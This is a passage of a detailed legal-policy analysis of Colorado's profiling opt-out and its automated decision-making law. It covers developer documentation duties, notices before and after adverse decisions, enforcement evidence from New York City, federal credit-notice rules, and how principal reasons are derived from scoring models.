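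If the company uses every extension, the two stages take 195 days, not counting the time the person needs to file the appeal. That may be tolerable in a dispute about a profile that the company keeps for years, but it is too long for someone whose rental application will be decided within a week. The rules do not expressly require the company to delay its decision while it handles the request, so that applicant's chance of opting out in time depends almost entirely on whether the application form included the opt-out.

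The rules are also vague about what happens to the application after a successful opt-out. They require the company to stop profiling the applicant but do not require it to decide the case by hand. The statute partly protects the applicant by barring a company from raising the price or reducing the availability of a service solely because someone used a right. However, this protection applies only where the change is "unrelated to feasibility or the value of a service". A company with no staff to assess applications could argue that a manual decision is not feasible.

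A property company could also rely on a more general exception in the Privacy Act, which does not restrict a company's ability to provide something a consumer has specifically requested, or to take steps at the consumer's request before entering a contract. Almost everyone who applies for a flat has asked for such steps, so if the exception covered any profiling of applicants, very little of the opt-out would be left. The better reading is narrower, because the company has to prove that the processing is necessary, reasonable and proportionate to the purpose. A property company that could check references and payslips would have trouble proving that it needs a score.

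After a person opts out, the company may still ask them to agree to profiling. The request must explain the decision, the data, the logic, the human role, why the profiling is relevant and what its consequences might be. Agreement does not count if the company obtained it through a dark pattern, an interface that manipulates people into a choice.

### Browser signals do not cover profiling

A universal opt-out mechanism automatically sends a person's opt-out choice to every website they visit. The best-known example is Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers and extensions can send. Since July 2024, Colorado has required companies that sell personal data or use it for targeted advertising to honour such signals if they are recognised.

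The statute requires companies to honor opt-outs sent through a universal mechanism only for advertising and the sale of data, not for profiling. Rule 5.03 confirms that they need not act on such requests for any other purpose. Another rule allows a mechanism to carry any of the three opt-outs, so a browser could in principle send a profiling opt-out, but companies would be free to ignore it.

The statute separately lets a consumer authorise someone else to opt out on their behalf, for any of the three purposes, including through browser settings, extensions or device settings. Read alone, that provision could support an automated opt-out from profiling. However, the company must comply only if it can confirm both the consumer's identity and the agent's authority with commercially reasonable effort, and it can't confirm either from an anonymous browser signal. An organisation that collected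 signed authorisations and sent the requests itself would be in a stronger position.

### The assessment that does not depend on a request

Whether or not anybody opts out, the Privacy Act also requires a company to carry out a data protection assessment before it begins profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial or physical injury, offensive intrusion into private affairs or other substantial injury. The company must identify the risks and the safeguards against them, and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

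For profiling, the Colorado Department of Law requires considerable detail. Where relevant to the risks, the assessment must cover:

- the training data and logic behind the system, and what its outputs are used for;
- what automated processing achieves that manual processing would not;
- the name of any purchased software, with evaluations of its accuracy and reliability;
- the degree of human involvement;
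- how the company tests for fairness and disparate impact, and the results.

The assessment duty covers all three levels of human involvement, so a company cannot avoid it by adding a human to the process. If the profiling contributes to one of the listed decisions, the company must update the assessment at least once a year and re-evaluate the profiling for fairness and disparate impact. It must keep each version for at least three years after the processing ends and give it to the attorney general within 30 days of a request.

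The Privacy Act therefore still imposes a duty much like the yearly impact assessment in the 2024 Colorado AI Act, for companies that are above the size thresholds and not exempt. The assessments are confidential and exempt from open-records requests, so an applicant has only the privacy notice's description of any bias testing.

### Decisions that the opt-out does not reach

The right to opt out is narrower than the list of decisions suggests. The Privacy Act exempts some whole organisations and some types of data, and together these exemptions remove most of the decisions on the list. The last column of this table is an estimate, because the effect of an exemption often depends on the facts and on federal definitions.

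| Decision on the list | Main exclusions | What probably remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lending and financial services | Financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law, and their affiliates | Very little |
| Insurance | The same, since that law generally treats insurers as financial institutions | Very little |
| Housing | Tenant-screening reports, so far as the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates their use | A large landlord's own scoring of applicants |
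| Education | Student records under FERPA; data that state universities and public bodies use for noncommercial purposes | Perhaps a large private college's scoring of applicants who have never enrolled |
| Employment opportunities | People acting as employees or job applicants; employment records | Almost nothing |
| Health care | Protected health information held by HIPAA entities and their contractors | Clinics and apps outside HIPAA |
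| Criminal justice | Data that courts, the state and local governments use for noncommercial purposes | Perhaps private companies acting on their own account |
| Essential goods and services | Public utilities' customer data; airlines | Large private suppliers of other essentials |

The Act lists "employment opportunities" among the decisions that trigger the opt-out, but its definition of a consumer excludes job applicants. Applicants therefore cannot opt out when an employer uses profiling to rank them. The right might still apply when a company profiles the job prospects of someone acting as a private individual.

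Lending is similar, since a bank that refuses a loan based on a credit model is usually exempt as an institution, whatever data it uses. The exclusion for credit reports also affects housing. A landlord who buys a score from a tenant-screening company is using a report that federal law generally regulates, so the applicant probably cannot opt out of it. The opt-out could apply in the earlier example because the property company used its own records.

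The ADMT Act lifted the exclusions for employees and job applicants, employment records, public utilities' customer data and public bodies' data, but only for requests to correct wrong data. It kept the exemptions for financial institutions, credit reports and health information, and it did not extend the opt-out to anyone new.

A job applicant whom a covered tool rejects in 2027 may therefore be entitled to an explanation, a correction and a human review, but could not have opted out of the tool's use beforehand. A rejected borrower is in much the same position. By contrast, if a large private supplier of essential goods turns a customer away because of an automated profile, the customer may have had a right to opt out but would have no right to a review, because the ADMT Act covers only essential government services.

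### How often people use it, and whether anyone enforces it

There appear to be no public figures on how many Coloradans have opted out of profiling. Companies must keep a record of each opt-out request and their response, so they could produce a count, but Parts 4 and 9 of the rules do not require them to publish one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether people choose not to opt out, never find the option or have their requests refused.

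Enforcement provides little evidence either, since no published Colorado case seems to concern the profiling opt-out. The Colorado Attorney General announced the start of Privacy Act enforcement on 12 July 2023. According to Orrick, the penalty can reach $20,000 per violation. Since 1 January 2025, companies have not been guaranteed 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

Colorado's known enforcement activity has concerned matters other than profiling. In September 2025, Colorado, California and Connecticut began a joint investigation of companies' compliance with Global Privacy Control, a signal that does not cover profiling, according to Captain Compliance's *Colorado’s Privacy Enforcement Heats Up*. Colorado also received $394,324 of an $18 million multistate settlement with the genetic-testing company 23andMe, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General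 Phil Weiser announces multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe*, but the settlement arose from a data breach.

Cybersecurity Law Report's *Assistant AG Highlights Colorado’s Next Phase of Privacy Regulation* reports that Andrea Lowe, an assistant attorney general, described the office's priorities at a privacy conference in 2026. They included the browser-signal investigation, sensitive data, mobile apps and data protection assessments. Closer scrutiny of assessments could affect profiling more than opt-out cases would, because an assessment covers everyone the system scores.

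California has more experience with the simpler opt-out from data sales, and it is not encouraging:

- In February 2026 a multiplatform entertainment company agreed to pay $2.75 million over allegations that it had not applied people's opt-outs across all the devices and services linked to their accounts, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* describes.
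- In October the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle claims that its app offered no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The state had called its existing process "cumbersome", Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'* adds.

Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reports that Senator Ron Wyden has also asked several state regulators to act together against companies that selectively ignore such requests. Two settlements and a senator's complaint do not show how common the problem is, and settled allegations are not findings. But they involve large consumer companies and a fairly mechanical task, whereas opting someone out of profiling is harder because the company has to find another way to make the decision.

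### Choice against burden

The best reason to have an opt-out is that people can use it before a decision is made. A human review comes after the rejection, and by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. Opting out also requires no proof that the score is wrong. Someone whose payment history reflects a former partner's debts may know that any model's score will be misleading, and may prefer to explain this to a person before the software produces a score.

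The right can also affect companies that receive very few requests. A company that wants to be able to refuse opt-outs has to involve someone who considers the case and can change the result, which may improve decisions even for applicants who have never heard of the Privacy Act. Any improvement depends on how strictly the attorney general reads "meaningful consideration". If a brief look at the score is enough, the company can refuse opt-outs with little effort and applicants gain nothing in return.

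The opt-out leaves a difficult judgement to the person with the least information. An applicant has to notice the link, understand the profiling and guess whether the software or an employee would treat them better. The guess could easily be wrong, since a score may favour people whom a hurried or prejudiced employee would reject. The applicant then has to repeat the process with every company, because no browser signal opts them out of profiling automatically.

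Opting out also doesn't help the people who are still profiled. If a model underrates tenants with irregular incomes, it will keep underrating the rest after the few who understood the notice have opted out. Correcting the model requires testing it, which the Privacy Act makes the company's responsibility through the yearly assessment.

The objection about burden is the stronger one as the law stands, mainly because the exemptions exclude the decisions people would have most reason to opt out of, such as those about loans and jobs. That is a good reason not to rely on the opt-out right as the main protection, but a weak reason to repeal it, since the assessment does not help an applicant who needs a decision this week. Extending browser signals to profiling would save people effort, but the legislature would probably have to do it because the statute limits the duty to honor them to advertising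 and data sales. It would also opt people out of every profile at once, including those that would have helped them.

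## What developers must document and what people must be told beforehand

A landlord who buys a tenant-screening tool usually cannot see how it works, so most of what an applicant can learn about it has to come from the company that made it. For that reason the ADMT Act puts its first information duty on the developer. From 1 January 2027, section 6-1-1702 requires a developer to make the following available to each deployer:

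- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for appropriate use, for monitoring and, where applicable, for meaningful human review;
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices and disclosures.

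The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the ADMT rules proposes more detailed documentation requirements. Developers would have to name the types of consequential decision the tool is intended for and the types it is not intended for. A screening company could write "for residential leases, not for hiring", but a general request to use the product responsibly would not be enough. Developers would also have to disclose whether the training data includes sensitive or biometric data. The instructions "should" also explain how to monitor the tool's results in aggregate, how to examine a single output, and how to find the main factors behind it. The draft uses "must" for most of the other items, so this one may be only advice.

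Neither the statute nor the August text requires developers to hand over test results, although the Colorado Department of Law's statement of purpose lists "testing" among the things the developer rules cover. A developer would have to disclose its tool's poor performance for some group as a known limitation only if it knew about it, so a developer that has never checked would have nothing to disclose. Large deployers may therefore have to bargain for evaluations of purchased software's accuracy, which their data protection assessments under the Colorado Privacy Act must include.

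The Act also doesn't require deployers to follow the monitoring instructions they receive. Ignoring them could still count against a landlord in a discrimination case, where a court divides the blame according to relative fault.

### Updates, limits and trade secrets

A developer must tell its deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to change the tool's intended use, or to change its outputs or performance in a way that matters for that use. For example, a screening company makes a material update if it retrains its model so that old evictions no longer lower the score, but not if it only changes the colour scheme. The developer can publish the details in public release notes, but it must tell each deployer directly that the notes exist.

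These duties apply when a developer creates a covered tool for consequential decisions, or when it learns that a customer is using the tool for such decisions in line with its intended and contracted uses. Another subsection limits the duties to uses for which the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed to influence such decisions. The two provisions can conflict. Suppose a company licenses general scoring software for any lawful business purpose, then learns that a bank uses it to grade loan applicants. The bank's use fits the contract, but the company can answer that it never sold the software for consequential decisions. The company probably has the better argument, since the limiting subsection contains the word "only", although the bank could reply that the bank itself "configured" the software for lending.

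A developer may withhold trade secrets and legally protected information if it notifies the deployer. The stricter August draft would require the developer to cite its legal authority for withholding and, if it is withholding trade secrets, to supply enough information to satisfy the Act without revealing them. The screening company might keep secret how many points it deducts for an eviction, but it would probably have to tell the landlord that evictions are among the main factors.

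Good documentation can also protect the developer. Colorado bans contract terms that shift liability for discrimination, but a developer can still rely on an indemnity clause if it met its documentation duties and the deployer used the tool for something the developer never intended, documented or contracted for. That gives developers a reason to describe their intended uses narrowly. A landlord has reason to read that description before signing, because the landlord may have to bear the liability alone for any use it leaves out.

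### Products built on another company's model

Section 1702 requires developers to inform deployers but not other developers, which leaves a gap when a company builds its product on someone else's model. The August draft tries to fill it with rules for a "midstream developer", a company that integrates covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. A midstream developer must reasonably obtain the component's documentation and make it available to the companies further down the chain.

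The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models and sells it to customers, who use it with their own data. The company must obtain, "to the extent possible", the developer documentation for any ADMT in its system. It must pass that documentation on if it markets, sells or configures the system to materially influence consequential decisions.

The maker of a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed, contracted or otherwise intended the component for use in covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and not if somebody integrates the component without its actual knowledge. A firm that offers a language model for general use, and prohibits its use for consequential decisions in its terms, may therefore not have to describe its training data to anyone. A company that builds an application on that model still has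 to document its own product, but it only has to describe training data "to the extent known". An employer that buys the application to grade job applicants could receive all the required documents and still learn very little about the model that grades them.

The draft also needs two corrections. It refers to documentation created under section 1704, which covers notices to consumers, but the reference should presumably be to section 1702. It also applies where the recipient "further configures" the product before using it, so a company that sells a finished product, the kind small landlords and employers are most likely to buy, could argue that it need not pass anything on.

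Deployers have good reason to settle all this in their contracts. A deployer that has to name the sources of its vendor's data after refusing someone will need the vendor's help. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the October draft presumes that deployers know these sources, and objects that tracing every one may be impossible.

### The notice before a decision

Before a deployer uses covered ADMT to materially influence a consequential decision, section 1704(1) requires it to give the person a clear and conspicuous notice. The deployer need only state that it used or will use covered ADMT in a consequential decision affecting the person, and explain how to obtain the additional information described in the section.

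Under section 1704(2), the deployer can comply by maintaining a prominent public notice that is reasonably accessible where it deals with consumers, such as a link or a posted sign close to the transaction. It does not have to notify people individually. A property company can reach every rental applicant with one notice beside the button that starts an application, and an employer can do the same on the page where people apply for jobs.

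The public notice works less well for people who never visit the place where it is posted. If recruiting software searches a database of professional profiles and rejects someone who has not applied, a notice on the employer's careers page does not reach them. The deployer would have trouble showing that the notice was accessible at a point of interaction, assuming the Act covers such a search.

California requires much more at this stage than Colorado, which leaves most of the detail until after an adverse outcome. As Zweifel-Keegan describes California's rules, a business must give notice by the time it collects the data, and must explain how to opt out, how the technology works, which categories of information affect the output, what role a human plays and how the business will make decisions about people who opt out.

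It is also unclear what someone gets by following the instructions in the Colorado notice before a decision. The "additional information" appears to mean the tool's name, version and developer and the data it used, but the statute requires deployers to offer a way to request these only after an adverse outcome. An applicant who asks on the day they apply may therefore have no right to an answer. The attorney general could fix this by rule, but the August draft had no separate rule on the advance notice.

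Before the rulemaking, EPIC and its partners recommended that the rules specify how deployers must give "clear and conspicuous" notice. SIFMA instead asked, in its *Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), for notice to be delivered at or before the point of collection and for permission to combine notices. SIFMA's proposed timing would match California's and also help applicants, since a notice that arrives after they have submitted their bank statements is of little use.

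### Language and accessibility

The statute requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. Under the August draft, they must use plain language and be readable on every device people use to deal with the deployer, including phones. Online notices must follow generally recognised standards such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.2, which cover matters like text contrast and screen readers. The deployer must explain how to get a paper notice in another format.

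Under the draft, a deployer must use the languages in which it ordinarily provides web pages, contracts and other information, and must write to existing customers in the language it normally uses with them. SIFMA had also opposed a fixed list of languages, and the draft does not include one. A company that advertises flats in Spanish therefore has to give the notice in Spanish, but a landlord who does everything in English probably does not, even if many applicants read English poorly. The rule is easy to follow, but it depends more on the deployer's habits than on the needs of the people the statute mentions.

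### A notice that complies and one that does not

A property company that leases in English and Spanish could place this text directly above the button that opens its application form, with the Spanish version beside it:

> We use automated screening software to help decide rental applications. It gives each application a score, which can affect whether we approve you and how large a deposit we ask for. You can call our leasing office or ask at the front desk to find out how to get more information about the software and the data it uses.

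The second sentence goes beyond the statutory minimum, but it lets the applicant know what is at stake. The company should post the same text in its office if people also apply there.

The next version would probably fail, especially if the company put it in the terms of use at the bottom of its home page, in English only:

> We may use advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence, to improve our services and your experience.

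Applicants can't tell from "may use" whether the company uses such a tool, and the text doesn't connect the technology to a decision about them. It gives no instructions for finding out more, and few people would see it before applying. Similar wording could almost be enough for a hospital, though, because its general notice to patients only has to cover the "use of advanced technologies", including covered ADMT.

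### Three years of records

Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. A developer's records include version identifiers, changelogs and the update notices it sent. The developer's period starts when it creates the record, and the deployer's starts on the date of the consequential decision. If a developer writes its documentation in January 2027 and a landlord uses the tool to refuse an applicant in December 2029, the developer may discard the documentation in January 2030, but the landlord needs records of that decision until December 2032 and should keep its own copy of the documentation.

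A public notice does not record who saw it, so a careful deployer would also save dated copies of the page. According to Fisher Phillips, the August draft specifies which records employers must keep. However, someone who concludes that their tool is not covered ADMT is not a "deployer" and has no duty under the Act to record why.

### What happened to similar notices in New York City

New York City provides the best available evidence on whether such notices appear in practice. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

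Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) tested compliance in the law's first year in *Null Compliance* by having 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an outsider cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the law, a condition Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning each group's selection or scoring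 rate was more than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. Employers with worse results may have decided that their tools were out of scope, or stopped using them.

At least five employers published an audit but no notice that the students could find. The audits suggest that these employers thought the law applied to them. Some may have notified candidates by email or post, which the city allows.

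The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) later examined the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools, and the city's helpline misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about them. The auditors did not establish that the 17 potential cases were violations, but their result makes it much harder to explain the missing notices by the law's scope alone.

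Colorado's notices will probably be more common than New York's were. A deployer does not have to commission or publish a bias audit, so it can post a notice inexpensively and without disclosing damaging figures. Fewer tools should fall outside the law, because a score that counts as much as the interviewers' scores is covered in Colorado but not necessarily in New York. Firms may also post notices when they don't need to, which would make it harder for applicants to tell when a tool really affects them.

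But a missing notice is ambiguous in Colorado too. A landlord who posts nothing may have no covered tool, may have wrongly decided that the tool is not covered, or may never have heard of the Act, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which. People rarely complain about a tool they don't know exists, so waiting for complaints is unlikely to work better in Colorado than it did in New York. The attorney general could learn more by checking a sample of employers and landlords known to be customers of screening companies, and asking those without a notice why they think the Act does not apply.

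## What a person must be told after an adverse decision

Applicants receive the details left out of the advance notice only if the decision goes against them. If a covered tool contributed to the adverse outcome, the deployer must send the person a disclosure within thirty days of the decision, under section 1704(3) of the ADMT Act.

### Refusals, cuts and worse terms

Colorado's statute defines an adverse outcome as a decision that denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces or restricts someone's access to an opportunity or service, or their pay. It covers more than outright refusals. In examples from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the ADMT rules, a student who applies for a full scholarship and gets half the tuition has had an adverse outcome, as have the 77 applicants left out when an employer's software picks ten people from a pool of 87 to interview.

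Prices and other terms count as adverse only if they are materially less favourable than those offered to "similarly situated" consumers and are also reasonably likely to limit, delay, effectively deny or fundamentally alter access.

A landlord could argue that two applicants with different risk scores are not similarly situated, so charging the riskier one more is never an adverse outcome. On that reading, the provision would almost never apply to a tool that sorts people consistently. The August draft instead compares people who want the same kind of flat, whatever their scores. In one example, a landlord must send a disclosure after charging a tenant a $2,500 deposit for a three-bedroom flat, having charged others between $1,500 and $2,500 for flats of the same size. The statute also requires that the extra charge be likely to limit the tenant's access, which the draft does not discuss.

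CCIA told the attorney general in July that the definition needed narrowing "on multiple fronts" to be workable. EPIC and its partners also asked for clarification, presumably hoping for a broader reading. Defining "similarly situated" would settle much of this, but the August draft did not define it.

### What the rules add to the statute

The August draft put the disclosure rules in Rule 6. In the October revision, Rule 6 covers material influence and the provision on data sources is in Rule 7.6, according to the citations in Crenshaw's comments for the US Chamber of Commerce. The table lists the August requirements, which may change in the final rules.

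| Item | Section 1704(3) | What the August draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | A plain-language description | The specific decision, with the date it takes effect where relevant |
| The tool's role | A plain-language description | Its specific purpose and role, and the role of any human reviewer or other automated system |
| Principal reasons | Not mentioned | Specific reasons; a reference to "internal standards or policies" is not enough |
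| Inferences | Not mentioned | What the deployer inferred, and from which personal data |
| Scores and profiles | Not mentioned | The person's own score, and the data behind it |
| Automatic-denial factors | Not mentioned | The factor, such as a credit score of 580 |
| Missing data | Not mentioned | That data was missing, and what the deployer would need to decide |
| The tool's name, version and developer, and the data used | On request, so far as the developer has supplied the information | On request, with every source of data identified by name |
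| Rights to correction and human review | An explanation of the rights and how to use them | The same, with a single method for using them and for requesting information |

Under the draft, a deployer must also send the disclosure in writing, by two methods if it has two, such as email and post. Printed copies must use type of at least 12 points. The deployer must provide a link that gives immediate access to the additional information, and must reply to requests made by post or email within ten business days.

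The rule's most important addition is the requirement to give the principal reasons for a decision, which was in the 2024 Colorado AI Act but which the legislature had dropped. A company challenging the rule would argue that the attorney general cannot restore what the legislature removed. The attorney general could reply that the Act orders him to "clarify and implement" the disclosure, and that the legislature wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information". That reply is fairly convincing for the reasons, since it is hard to explain how a score led to a refusal without saying what lowered it. It is less convincing for the person's exact score, because a deployer can explain a score's role without revealing its value.

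Under the draft, a deployer has not complied if it cannot explain how the tool influenced the decision or cannot accurately give the principal reasons. The statute excuses a deployer from passing on information that the developer never supplied, but only for the details available on request. Fisher Phillips concluded that employers will not be able to use a tool for hiring in Colorado if its vendor cannot produce the reasons behind an individual output.

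Deployers may still withhold trade secrets and information protected by law, but must tell the person they have done so. The Act also does not require an explanation that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud, money laundering or cyberattack. Neither exception gives a landlord good grounds to withhold an ordinary reason such as a short rental history.

### A tenant with a score of 82

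One of the August examples concerns a tenant whose landlord asks for two months' rent as a security deposit instead of one. The landlord's system has produced a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, using the tenant's rental history and credit score. Another example shows how to describe an employee's part in setting a deposit. Together they suggest a disclosure along these lines:

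> We set your security deposit at two months' rent instead of one. The principal reason is that an automated system scored your risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on your rental history and credit score. An employee reviewed the score and the information used to produce it.

The landlord would add instructions for getting more information, correcting the data and asking for a human review.

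This is far more than most tenants learn today, and it gives this tenant something to check. The tenant still does not learn which of the two inputs mattered more, what in the rental history counted against them, or what score would have kept the deposit at one month. Nor do they learn how other tenants score, and an 82 means something different if most score about 80 than if most score 30. The draft allows a deployer to give such context, for example the five most common outputs and the percentage of people who received each, but does not require it. The statement about the employee is also uninformative, since it would be true whether the employee spent an hour on the file or glanced at it.

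The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, and even "health condition information". Kerry Thornhill, who filed a comment on the October draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that an applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to look into. If the applicant learns that the reason was four recorded months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve, they can dispute the record, how the requirement was applied or the conclusion drawn from it. Thornhill asked for reasons that identify how the tool's output contributed to the result and that distinguish what produced the output from why the institution acted on it.

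The automatic-denial rule has a similar gap. A rejected applicant may learn that their credit score of 580 led to an automatic refusal, but not whether they needed 581 or 680. The rule on missing data is more useful because it requires the deployer to list what it lacks, which in one example is five years of employment history and all active professional licences. However, the deployer need not accept the missing documents until the person asks for a human review, so emailing them without requesting one may achieve nothing.

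How much these gaps matter depends partly on the right to a review, which some firms want to limit. In September SIFMA (2026) proposed letting businesses refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit-card denials, if reassessment would be commercially unreasonable and the disclosure clearly states the criteria that led to the denial. People affected by such a change would have almost nothing but the disclosure, and one that gave only the type of data would not be enough to replace a review.

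### Sources of data by name

The draft requires a deployer to name each data broker, database, court, school, employer and social media company that supplied data to the tool. If the data passed through a broker, the deployer must name the broker and the original source. A tenant whose score includes someone else's eviction could then find out which court's record was wrong and which company passed it on.

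The October version kept this requirement. Crenshaw wanted deployers to name only categories of sources, such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies". He argued that the word "categories" in the statute's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" would be unnecessary if a deployer had to name every source. That does not follow, because "categories" describes the data. The name of a credit bureau does not reveal whether the landlord obtained a credit score, an address history or both.

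His practical objection, that tracing every source may be impossible, is better. The August draft repeats the statute's limit to information that the developer has supplied, but omits that limit from the detailed rule on naming sources. As a fallback, Crenshaw proposed requiring only the direct supplier's name. That would be much easier for deployers, though the tenant would have to trace the eviction back through the supplier. A fairer compromise would be to require the names that the deployer has or can reasonably get from its vendor.

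Colorado is unusual in requiring the deployer to send the main explanation without a request. California gives people more information about how the tool works, but only if they request it under a right of access. As Zweifel-Keegan describes it, they can learn the system's purpose, the parameters and output in their own case, how the business used the output, and how it will use it in future decisions. The EU's right to an explanation also depends on a request.

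### The older federal notices

Lenders have decades of experience with explanations of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify the applicant within thirty days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that they have sixty days to ask for them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. Colorado's draft borrows some of these rules almost directly, including the treatment of automatic-denial factors.

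The draft also repeats a weakness in the official commentary on Regulation B, which allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The draft's "length of employment" example does the same.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when someone uses a consumer report, such as a credit file or a tenant-screening report, to make an unfavourable decision. The user of the report must tell the person affected which agency supplied it, that the agency did not make the decision, and how to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the user relied on a credit score, they must also disclose the score and the key factors behind it. Employers must provide the report before they reject someone because of it. The FCRA does not generally require an employer or landlord to give its own reasons for the decision.

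Lenders may also owe an FCRA notice when they grant credit on worse terms because of a report. The terms are compared with the best terms that a substantial proportion of the lender's customers receive, so charging everyone with the same score the same rate does not excuse the lender from giving notice.

Both federal duties remain in force. Statutes impose them, so only Congress can repeal them, but the agencies can change how strictly they interpret and enforce them.

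### When one notice is enough

AFSA welcomed the draft for specifying what a creditor's federal notice must contain to also serve as the Colorado notice. A lender would add to that notice instructions for getting more information about the tool and its data, and an explanation of the rights to correction and human review. The Colorado deadline should rarely be hard to meet after an ordinary refusal, since it runs from the decision, while the federal deadline usually runs from the completed application.

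But the August draft is more lenient than the statute in two ways. It lets the combined notice omit the description of the tool's role that the statute requires, apparently on the assumption that the federal notice explains enough. A lender could therefore follow the draft while telling a borrower which tool it used, but not whether the tool made the decision or only advised someone. The draft also extends the arrangement to everyone who must send an FCRA notice, while the statute mentions only creditors.

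Strangely, the extension would let an employer explain less to job applicants if it bought a background report. In the draft's example of 87 applicants, the employer's tool uses information from a consumer report. The employer can add the information about the tool and the applicants' rights to the FCRA notice it sends the 77 people it did not select, and omit a separate Colorado disclosure. Since the FCRA does not require the employer to give reasons, those applicants may never receive any. In another example, an employer whose tool relies only on performance scores and a coding test must give its principal reasons for refusing a promotion. The attorney general could correct this difference by requiring every combined notice to include the principal reasons.

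The combined notice will still matter a great deal to the financial industry. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that the Colorado rules will influence AI policy more widely because the Colorado Act applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt.

### Finding the principal reasons in a simple score

Even a landlord who wants to give accurate reasons has to decide how to find them. Suppose a tenant score has three inputs, each rated from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Payment history counts for 50% of the score, income for 30% and length of rental history for 20%. The landlord accepts anyone who scores at least 65.

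An applicant has ratings of 60 for payment history, 50 for income and 40 for length of rental history. The score is:

(0.5 × 60) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 40) = 30 + 15 + 8 = 53

The applicant is 12 points short of the pass mark. To say which input was most responsible, the landlord needs to compare the applicant's ratings with those of other applicants. For credit scores, the commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with either the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average for all applicants. The lender then multiplies the difference in each rating by that input's weight.

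Suppose applicants who barely pass have average ratings of 64, 70 and 60, for an average score of 65. Applicants as a whole average 80, 60 and 50, for a score of 68.

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Points below those who barely passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.5 | 60 | 0.5 × (64 − 60) = 2 | 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10 |
| Income | 0.3 | 50 | 0.3 × (70 − 50) = 6 | 0.3 × (60 − 50) = 3 |
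| Length of rental history | 0.2 | 40 | 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4 | 0.2 × (50 − 40) = 2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 53 | 12 | 15 |

The applicant's main problem is income and payment history comes last when the comparison is with people who barely passed, but payment history comes first by a wide margin when the comparison is with all applicants. Both calculations are correct. Many of the people who barely passed also had weak payment records but made up for them with higher incomes, so payment history does little to distinguish this applicant from them.

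If the landlord lists only two reasons, the choice of reasons can affect whether the applicant finds an error. Suppose the payment record wrongly includes a former partner's debt. Under the first comparison, the notice would mention income and length of rental history, so the applicant would have no particular reason to check the payment record.

An applicant who wants to pass next time needs another calculation. Raising the score by 12 points would take an increase of 24 in the payment rating, 40 in the income rating or 60 in the rental history rating. The payment rating needs the smallest increase, though payment history was the least important reason under the first comparison.

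The August draft does not specify which method a deployer should use. A landlord could choose whichever produces the less awkward reasons, and could switch methods between applicants. The rules should at least require deployers to pick a method in advance, apply it consistently and keep a record of it. With only three inputs, listing them all with their effects would be better still.

### Why complex models are harder to explain

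The calculation works because the score is a sum, so each input has a separate effect. Many machine-learning models also respond to combinations of inputs. If a model deducts 12 points only when an applicant has both a low income and a short rental history, fixing either problem would restore all 12 points. Each input therefore appears to account for the whole deduction when measured alone, and the two effects add up to 24 points.

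Explanation methods deal with this differently. SHAP, one of the best known, is based on a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain. It averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, which here would give each input 6 points. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Both are reasonable approximations, but they measure slightly different things, and both depend on settings such as the comparison group or the size of the changes.

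In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues compared six explanation methods across several models and data sets. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most and in what order. The data scientists the team interviewed and surveyed tended to resolve these differences with ad hoc rules, such as relying on a favourite method. Two vendors could therefore examine the same refusal by the same model and give a Colorado deployer different principal reasons for it.

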